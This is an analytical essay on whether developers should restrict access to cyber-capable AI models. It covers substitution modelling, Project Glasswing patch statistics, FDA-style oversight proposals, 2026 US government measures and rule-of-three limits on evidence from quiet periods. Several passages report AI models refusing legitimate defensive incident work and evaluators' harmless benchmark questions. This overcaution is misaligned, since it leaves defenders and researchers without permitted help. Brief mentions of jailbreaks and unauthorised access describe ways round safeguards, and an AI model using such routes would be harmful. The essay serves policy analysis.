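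The calculation compares four policies. A developer can keep access to its AI model restricted, give selected defenders early access and then publish the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none.

It begins with the chance that each group finds an adequate substitute while the gate is up. Commey assumes a constant rate of success, λ, so the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is:

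1 − e^(−λt)

In the baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait an average of about 13 months for a substitute and defenders about 17. After one year, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance.

Publishing the weights raises both chances to 100%. What each group gains is the usefulness of the ability, *q*, multiplied by the chance that the group would still have lacked it:

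gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

After a year, that comes to a gain of 0.39*q* for sophisticated attackers and 0.50*q* for defenders, so defenders gain more if the ability is equally useful to both. Commey's baseline makes the ability somewhat more useful to attackers, which brings the gains closer together, at about 0.43 for sophisticated attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value.

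To convert these gains into protection and harm, Commey multiplies the defenders' gain by the protection each unit of ability provides, and each attacker group's gain by the harm each unit causes. Release looks better when the protection exceeds the total harm plus a penalty added because the weights can't be recalled. The full version also counts other benefits of access, such as privacy and competition.

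Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers always strengthens the case for release, but it doesn't by itself determine the best policy. In the baseline, the best policy is a head start of about 1.7 years followed by publication. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and the permanent gate is third. Commey then varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations, and the permanent gate was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32% with wider ones. It also depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that input's range to 38% in the highest. Critics who mention only foreign spies and organised crime leave out opportunistic attackers, whom a gate is most likely to stop.

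Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages don't estimate how often real gates are justified. Nobody has measured how long attackers need to find a substitute, or how many opportunistic attackers a public release would create. None of the four policies matches the release of Fable 5, which anyone could use but whose weights Anthropic kept private. A release like that lets in casual misusers but can be reversed, so Commey's ranking doesn't apply to it.

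The list of evidence that Commey wants before a decision is more widely useful. In shortened form:

| Who decides | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Developer | Substitutes available to each group; effects of malicious retraining; users newly able to act; obstruction of legitimate work; worst cases |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Evasion of account controls; how concentrated abuse is; refusals of legitimate incident work; coverage of logs; users moving to substitutes |
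| Businesses adopting a model | Total cost; where data is stored; speed; dependence on the supplier; in-house security skills |
| Security and open-source groups | Time from access to a tested patch; maintainers covered; speed of installation; help to attackers |
| Regulators | Substitutes worldwide; ability to enforce rules across borders; incident data |

Commey also wants the decision-maker to state in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign model weights, a large fall in running costs or a failure to deliver promised patches.

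### Defenders' delay and the head start

One incident shows how safeguards can obstruct defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

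This is good evidence that blocks can hinder urgent defensive work, but it doesn't show how often they do or how much delay they cause. Hugging Face also had a substitute available. The company itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted fallback ready for work the safeguards block.

Differential access is a strategy for reducing this kind of delay without opening a model to everyone. A developer shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The developer promotes low-risk abilities widely, manages access to riskier ones, and by default denies the most dangerous to all but a few. Within those limits, it chooses which defenders get access by how much others depend on them and how safely they can use the model. Project Glasswing took a similar approach.

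Organisations such as small water utilities are hard cases because they matter a great deal but may have no security staff. Giving them a powerful hacking model could achieve nothing or create a new risk. A developer can instead let a skilled security firm use the model on their behalf, or build the model into a product. Critics reply that a selected group always leaves someone out, such as the volunteer who maintains a small piece of code used in thousands of products. Commey's baseline accounts for this by assuming that a selected group has 48% of the reach that defenders have under open release.

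A head start also has to be long enough to use. It protects people only if the selected defenders deploy their fixes before attackers find a substitute and before the developer opens the model. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts for time τ, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates, in which defenders take about five months on average, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance drops to 11%, and a longer head start hardly helps. A developer who justifies a restriction by the head start it gives defenders should therefore be able to show that protection is reaching users.

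### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Reuters reported in October that Glasswing had helped to uncover more than 100,000 software flaws, the largest figure given for the project's benefits. The number is hard to use without knowing how many flaws were serious or how many the partners fixed, and companies often patch their own products without announcing it.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its own scans of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Most of the May figures below come from its first update on the project. By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, who had fixed 97. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard.

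| Stage | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flagged flaws that people checked | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Share of checked flaws that were real | 90.6% (rated high or critical only) | 94.2% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for checked flaws cover only those the model had rated high or critical. It had flagged 6,202 such flaws, and checkers had assessed 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but that only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave an October count of more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and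 human checking was still the bottleneck.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked as "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 is the number for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of benefit.

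VulnCheck has better reason to doubt the 94.2%. That figure covers only the flaws that people checked, a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Those reports came from a newer service that sends them without human review. The rejections show how much checking the service leaves to maintainers, but they don't contradict the rate for reviewed flaws.

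The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from about 6% in May to 12% in November, if Anthropic counted patches the same way on both dates. Reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled over the same months, from 1,499 to 4,458. When it announced its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

People can use this backlog to argue for wider access, because the flaws are already in the software and more defenders with good tools could fix more of them. Code owners seem to work especially fast. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, users patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Anthropic credits this largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Unpatched flaws also don't stay secret, and attackers may be finding some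 of them. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November, and it takes this to mean that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first.

The same backlog can also be a reason to delay wider access. A public model would help more attackers find unpatched flaws before maintainers have fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to design patches. Giving the model to thousands more bug hunters would increase the number of reports without adding anyone to handle them.

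Which argument is stronger depends on who gets access. Widening it to people who can repair the code, such as a company's own engineers, should speed up patching. Widening it to people who only find flaws probably won't. But a developer can't wait for the backlog to clear, because it is growing. In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The effect of these efforts on the time from discovery to an installed patch is better evidence for or against the restriction than another large count of discoveries.

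VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have exploited two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger has been exaggerated. But the figure is weak evidence of what public access would do, because defenders found and reported these flaws. An attacker with the same model would look for flaws that nobody had reported.

### Testing the claim about substitutes

The demand to show that a restriction prevents harm is impossible to meet literally, because nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen. But a developer can show that its model does something dangerous that available substitutes don't. It is reasonable to ask for this evidence, which requires testing the substitutes.

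Sources disagree about whether Mythos has stronger cyber capabilities than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier flatly denies that it finds software flaws better than they do. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos, although one major test put Mythos narrowly ahead. But Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

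The Firefox comparison is loose, since the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But several of these claims could be true together, because finding a flaw and running a whole attack are different abilities, and a model can be an adequate substitute in one but not the other.

A substitute also has to be available to attackers, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was itself restricted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that the company trained the model mainly to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. An attacker's alternative was therefore the public model, either with its refusals in place or with a jailbreak that got around them. Testers can measure what attackers could do in each case, much as Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models in June.

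Critics can reply that no test will reveal what a foreign intelligence agency has in secret, and that a developer could keep any restriction forever by demanding that public tools fully replace the model on every task. Both points are fair. Tests of publicly available tools show the least that attackers can do without the restricted model, so they tend to overstate the difference it makes to the best-equipped attackers. If the tests still find almost no difference, the developer has little reason to restrict the ability tested.

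The result will go out of date. Commey cites the AI Security Institute's finding in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. A comparison made in April may therefore be wrong by autumn. This is a good reason to repeat it on a fixed schedule and to let a restriction lapse if nobody can justify it again.

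The first developer to release a dangerous ability may cause a large increase in harm, but because the baseline then moves, every later developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. If each company expects the others to go ahead, each may treat the harm as inevitable and help to bring it about. Critics answer that one company's restraint can't solve this and only common rules could. That is true for the companies that follow, but the leading company can't excuse its release by pointing to substitutes that don't exist yet.

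Comparisons between a restricted model and public tools can easily miss differences in speed and scale. A public tool might be able to find any single flaw that the restricted model finds, but take a hundred times as long. A tester who checked the outputs one by one would conclude that the restricted model added nothing, even though it could let an attacker try a thousand companies instead of ten.

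The reply is that open-weight models can let attackers run many attacks cheaply. The AI Security Institute used advertised prices to estimate that one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. At those prices, an attacker would get better value from Opus only if it succeeded more than about 70 times as often. The estimates leave out labour, equipment and success rates, so they can't show whether any restricted model would give attackers better value. A useful test would give the same people the same targets with each model and count successful attacks per day and per dollar.

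## The view that outsiders should judge the evidence, as with drugs

A developer usually earns more when it widens access to a model. It also chooses the tests, keeps the logs and picks which results to publish. Supporters of outside oversight think one company shouldn't do all of this, even if its staff are honest and careful.

The case for outside judges holds even if developers are honest. Suppose a developer expects $100 million in profit from opening a model to the public, and customers would gain another $50 million. Everyone agrees there is a 1% chance of an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, which exceeds the $150 million in total gains, so the release would be bad for society. But if the developer would have to pay only $1 billion of that damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, far less than its expected profit. Better evidence wouldn't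 resolve this conflict, because the developer and the public could agree on every number and still want different decisions.

The same incentive can affect the evidence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should look for as many failures as possible. *After Mythos*, an essay from the AI policy group ARI, gives a possible example of a company being lenient with itself. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, but allegedly released it without some safeguards that critics thought the rating required.

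It isn't always in a developer's interest to widen access, though. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public. A restriction can also be good advertising, and AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the powers of the technology it sells. An outside judge should therefore be able to question restrictions as well as releases.

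### Which FDA powers the proposals borrow

Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, responded to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April with *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*. He wrote that no US federal agency had the authority to set guardrails for such a technology. California and New York make developers disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither state lets a regulator pause a release or demand extra safeguards. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

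Most people who use the phrase "an FDA for AI" mean approval before sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. But the FDA also has powers over drugs already on sale, and these are a closer match for a model that some people already use.

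| FDA power after approval | What it means for a drug | What it could mean for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Required studies | The company must run further studies while it sells the drug | The developer must estimate missed misuse after each widening |
| Compulsory reports | The company must report suspected harms it learns of | The developer must report serious misuse and jailbreaks |
| Label changes | The company must add warnings or revise the approved uses | The developer must publish known weaknesses or change the permitted tasks |
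| Restricted distribution | Prescribers, pharmacies or patients must meet set conditions | Users must pass vetting, perhaps with a cap on their number |

The FDA can also take a drug off the market. AI developers already voluntarily practise a form of restricted distribution. The bigger gap is that nobody makes them do the equivalent of a required study. A regulator with the FDA's powers could order them to measure the misuse that goes undetected, which their 2026 announcements left out.

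AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this production of evidence as the most useful lesson from drug regulation. Before the FDA existed, people knew little about how drugs worked, because companies had no strong reason to find out. The institute also wants companies to demonstrate benefits, since a regulator can't weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has measured. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency for AI.

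ARI proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, as industries such as aviation do. It states a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and doubts that remain. For Anthropic's August change to its biology blocks, the claim might be that the new classifier misses no more harmful requests than the old one. The evidence would be the share of a fixed test set that each version caught. Outsiders could then challenge the stated assumptions, one of which would be that real attackers write requests like those in the set.

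Other proposals focus on what happens after release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no regulator can certify an AI system in advance for every tool and setting it might encounter, and calls for continuous evaluation in real use. Williams and Scurrell want outside bodies to combine automated simulations and expert attacks with monitoring after release.

### The FDA's weaker half

Modeling AI oversight on the FDA's powers after approval would mean copying the part of the system that works less well. AI Now Institute finds that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 studies they had committed to and submitted another 8 for review, leaving 51 (60%) neither fulfilled nor under review. For medical AI, Williams and Scurrell cite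 a finding that only 9% of the AI-based health tools on the FDA's register have a plan for monitoring after release.

Companies have less reason to cooperate once they have what they wanted. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies behave well with the FDA largely because they need it to approve their next, more profitable products. A drug company that skips a promised study loses some goodwill but keeps selling the drug.

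A regulator of restricted AI models could have more leverage than this, because developers widen access in steps. It could refuse to let a developer extend access from vetted companies to the general public until the developer had finished the study it promised at the previous step. The regulator would lose this leverage if the developer published the model's weights, so any study it wanted would have to be finished before then.

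### Where approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell are sceptical of simply copying the FDA, but they don't say approval regulation for AI is impossible. One problem they raise is that approval needs a clearly defined product, and people can alter a model after its release by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. The company making the changes may also not have built the model, and may know much less about it than the company that did.

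Requiring approval only at launch also misses risks that arise earlier. A failed drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but thieves could steal and use a model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models would need approval before training, and note that regulators might detect the largest training runs by how much computing power they use.

The hardest problem for this view is measuring the risk. Drug regulators have decades of data on harms such as liver damage, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harms from AI. Testers tend to check for disasters they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

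Some of these difficulties are smaller for restricted models that run on a developer's own servers. Few companies make such models, the regulator would know who they are, and the developer has logs of every session. But the regulator would find it just as hard as the developer does to estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Without that estimate, the regulator would also be guessing, though it would have no profit motive.

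### Delay and political favour

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on July 3 that "there will not be an FDA for AI". According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". But Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said officials were considering a requirement that developers prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*.

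The history of drug approval supports the objection about delay. According to Out of Control, the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Out of Control cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials can expect blame if they approve a harmful product, but few people notice those who suffer because a useful one came late. A regulator of restricted models would probably have the same bias towards delay, and the unnoticed victims would include organisations whose software flaws nobody found in time.

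David Sacks made a related point to the G20 in September, complaining that new drugs can take years to win approval while AI companies introduce new models every two months (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). At that pace, about six newer models would be out by the end of a year-long review, and even a 30-day review would take up half the time before the next release. This is a good argument against making every new model wait for approval. It is a much weaker argument against requiring studies and reports, which a developer can produce while people use the model.

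The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July that an agency with authority to approve models would invite capture by industry and punishment of companies the government dislikes. The AI Now Institute, which is much friendlier to regulation, also sees a risk of capture. Drug companies' fees pay for the FDA's reviews, and the agency has to account to those companies for its budget. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* raises the concern that officials would block the release of models whose answers they consider "woke".

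Cato nevertheless prefers the FDA's procedures to what the White House did in 2026, which it calls "a licensing system in disguise". The difference, Hyperdimensional explains, is that a statute lists the grounds on which the FDA may reject a drug. The agency must also explain in writing what is wrong with the drug, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Cato wants Congress to create a similarly limited system for AI that covers only significant risks, a position closer to Posner's than the two sides' rhetoric suggests.

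### What outside judgement consisted of in 2026

The first known attempt by outsiders to stop a widening came in late April, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. According to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, officials had security concerns and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new users without slowing down the government's own use. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, reports that an unnamed official confirmed to Bloomberg's reporters that the White House opposed the plan.

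There was some evidence for the security concern, as a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. But the worry about computing power concerned the government's interests as a customer. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused the military unconditional use of its software. So the government had its own interests in the matter it was judging. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, twice as many as in the expansion the White House had opposed.

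On June 2, the day of that expansion, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers, which Hyperdimensional describes as 30 days of testing before deployment. Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

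Developers soon had reason to doubt that the process was voluntary. Later in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models temporarily. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The events of June showed that it mattered whether the government could block a release. But Krishnan, who had left the White House by late July, called that question moot in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, on the grounds that officials and developers wanted the same things.

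In July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the government approve which partners receive new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). In early August leading developers accepted the framework required by the executive order. But Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the public didn't know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or which partners got early access.

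There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy, since developers could train a model to do well on a published test and attackers could learn from the test's details. But that argument doesn't justify hiding which kinds of evidence count or whether a given model passed. Outsiders who can't learn even that much have to trust the government as they previously had to trust the developer.

The government's other main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It and other institutes found weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Its access to models has depended on agreements with developers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported on further agreements in May, under which officials could review models but weren't blocking releases. In a Lawfare podcast, Dean Ball, who writes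 Hyperdimensional, discussed a proposal to use CAISI for voluntary testing, partly because the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require it.

Developers can end voluntary access whenever they choose. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, although similar American organisations got it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Three months earlier, the institute had produced the most worrying published result on Fable 5, partial progress towards a universal jailbreak. That doesn't show why Anthropic left the institute out. But a drug company that wants to sell in Britain can't skip the British regulator for any reason.

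Private evaluators could use Fable 5, but its classifiers blocked or rerouted many of their questions. The newsletter The Batch collected their experiences in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*:

- Vals AI met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when the weaker model could step in and 56% when refusals counted as failures.
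- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them.
- The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test at all, because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days.

Most of these evaluators wanted to measure general ability, so their results are better evidence about blocks on harmless questions than about misuse. Independent evaluators could test whether Fable 5's safeguards held, but not how dangerous the model would be if they failed, because Mythos 5, the version with fewer blocks, wasn't public. The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal also involves a real conflict, since Anthropic needs the stored data for its monitoring.

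### Who collects, who sees and who decides

Calls for an "FDA for AI" combine three questions that have separate answers. The table compares the drug system with the arrangements for AI in 2026.

| Case | Who collects the data | Who can see it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug in the US | Mainly the company, under the FDA's rules | The FDA, and the public in part | The FDA |
| Mythos Preview in April | Anthropic and its partners | Anthropic, and the public in part | Anthropic |
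| Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies, through classified tests | Officials and participating developers | The developer, on paper |
| Gold Eagle, as reported | Not public | Not public | The government |
| Private tests of Fable 5 | Evaluators, with the safeguards on | The public, for most results | Anthropic |

Drug companies run their own trials, while the FDA sets the requirements, sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, and decides whether to approve the drug. Developers of restricted models would also have to collect most of the data, because they hold the logs. Outsiders can tell developers what to count, and can run their own tests of safeguards and of the alternatives available to attackers.

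Letting outsiders see the data would bring the quickest improvement, and the objections to an FDA for AI apply least to this change, because it doesn't delay releases or give officials a veto they could abuse. Inspectors could read samples of the logs in confidence and publish only the totals, since publishing everything would expose customers' private work and give attackers working jailbreaks. Banking has long worked in a similar way, and Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI has nowhere near that many examiners, and few people can judge a jailbreak.

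Choosing who should judge the evidence is harder. Hyperdimensional uses the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's distinction between democratic questions, such as how much risk of catastrophe a country will accept, and technical ones, such as how severe a particular jailbreak is. Elected politicians should answer the democratic questions, and Hyperdimensional would leave the technical ones to competing private bodies under public supervision. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body that would set standards for its members, which Krishnan compares to the film studios' ratings system. Rivals have the skill to find each other's mistakes, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but they all profit from wider access and might go easy on a competitor whose vote they will need later.

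Whoever decides should have to give reasons in writing, as the FDA does. Under that rule, the White House would have had to explain in April how much of its objection to giving 70 more organisations access was about attacks and how much was about its own supply of computing power.

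## What a period without known harm can show

Months of use without known harm give some support for widening access to a restricted model, but usually much less than they seem to. Someone will eventually cite such a period as a reason to widen access, and OpenAI said something close to this when it released the full GPT-2. A short calculation shows how much support it gives.

### The rule of three

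Imagine *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown chance *p* of a harmful event. A trial might be one patient having an operation, or one organisation using a model for one day. The chance that all *n* trials pass without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a clean record takes a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they can't reject solves:

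(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, and 3/*n* is called the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that doctors use it for any *n* above 30 and remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

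The rule also applies to tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still give harmful answers to as many as 0.57% of similar prompts, or about 1 in 174.

The true rate may be far below the bound of 3/*n*, or even zero, and a clean record does rule out high rates. How much a clean record should change anyone's mind depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur compares two possibilities, a given harm rate and half that rate, after 520 clean trials. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean record favours the lower one by about 14 to 1. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is only about 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

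For harms that rare, a single event is much better evidence than a long period without one. One harmful answer in the same 520 trials would nearly double the odds that the higher rate is the true one. Drug regulators seem to weigh evidence this way. In 2005, a few cases of a rare brain infection were enough to take natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, off the market.

### Harm that nobody notices

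The rule of three assumes that someone notices every event. Detection sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real harmful events that monitoring and reporting together would notice. It is hard to estimate, but its effect on the bound is simple. If each event has a chance *s* of coming to light, the chance of a *known* event in any trial is *p* × *s*. A clean record limits only that product, so:

*p* ≤ 3/(*n* × *s*)

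Suppose a developer gives 200 organisations access to a restricted model, and 90 days pass without a known harmful event. That is 18,000 organisation-days of exposure. If the developer would have noticed any harmful event, the upper bound on the rate is 3/18,000, or one event per 6,000 organisation-days. For the original 200 organisations, that would mean at most about 12 events a year.

The developer now wants to admit 20,000 organisations, which would use the model for 7.3 million organisation-days a year. At one event per 6,000 organisation-days, that is about 1,200 events a year. If the developer notices only one event in ten, the same 90 days without a known event are compatible with about 12,000 events a year.

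### What happens to the bound after widening

The numbers of organisations and days turn out not to matter much. Take *N* organisations that have been quiet for *T* days, so that *n* = *N* × *T*. If the developer then multiplies the number of organisations by *k*, the next *T* days will contain *k* × *N* × *T* organisation-days. Multiplying that by the upper bound gives:

*k* × *N* × *T* × 3/(*N* × *T* × *s*) = 3*k*/*s*

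A quiet period is therefore compatible with up to 3/*s* events in the next period of the same length if nothing changes, and with up to *k* times as many if access is widened *k*-fold. These limits are the same whether the quiet period involved 50 organisations or 5,000. The table gives the result for the 200 organisations and their 90 quiet days.

| Organisations in the next 90 days | Events compatible with the record if all come to light | If half do | If one in ten does |
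|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no widening) | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 400 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 20,000 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |

Whether these numbers are alarming depends on how serious each event is. Three hundred attempts to scan somebody else's website might be tolerable, but 300 break-ins to hospital computer systems would not be.

Waiting longer before widening access strengthens the evidence, but slowly. A full year without a known harmful event at 200 organisations would still be compatible with 300 events a year at 20,000 organisations. The developer would have to wait 300 years without a known event to bring that figure down to one a year.

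Widening in smaller steps works better. If the developer goes from 200 organisations to 2,000 and the true rate is at the top of the bound, it should expect to notice about 30 events in the next 90 days. This number is the same whatever share of events it detects, because detecting a smaller share makes the bound on the true rate proportionally higher. The developer would almost certainly learn that something was wrong before widening access further. If those 90 days are also quiet, the bound falls about tenfold. Anthropic took a smaller step of this kind in June, when it expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. If all events come to light, a fourfold step is compatible with up to 12 events over the next eight weeks, the length of time the first partners had had the model.

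The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the quiet period before looking at the data. Suppose instead that it watches the record continuously and widens access as soon as 90 days have passed since the last incident. If incidents happen once a month on average, any given 90-day window has only a 5% chance of being quiet. But a developer that waits for a quiet window will see one after about 19 months on average, even if the incident rate hasn't changed.

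Some methods avoid this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound on the chance that the next session will contain a *kind* of failure that nobody has yet seen. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever the developer decides to stop. It is useful before widening access because a developer can often fix or prepare for the failures it knows about. In its basic form, the method assumes that the test sessions are independent draws from the use the model will get after release.

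### Why no quiet period can rule out a rare catastrophe

If the worry is a single enormous event, such as an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, a detection sensitivity near 1 is reasonable because everyone would notice, though they might not know that an AI model was involved. Even so, a record without such an event is almost no evidence that the model is safe. If a model would cause one catastrophe a year, on average, once 20,000 organisations had it, then with 200 organisations there would be a 99.75% chance of no catastrophe in 90 days.

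A developer would need 300 years without a catastrophe across 20,000 organisations to show, with 95% confidence, that catastrophes will happen no more than once a century on average across those organisations combined. If only 200 organisations had access, showing the same thing would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

Engineers faced the same problem when they began using software to control aircraft. Some of that software had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in software that just met this standard. The wait was over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, a single failure would be far too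 little data for a confident estimate.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in real life, but a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. An AI developer can send a model millions of test prompts in a day, but that speeds up only what happens inside the model. Nobody can shorten the time criminals take to discover the model, think of a use for it and pick a victim.

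Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. With their way of representing complete ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

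With no other evidence, a model that has run for 1,000 hours without known harm has an even chance of running for 1,000 more without it. An even chance of a billion such hours would require first observing a billion.

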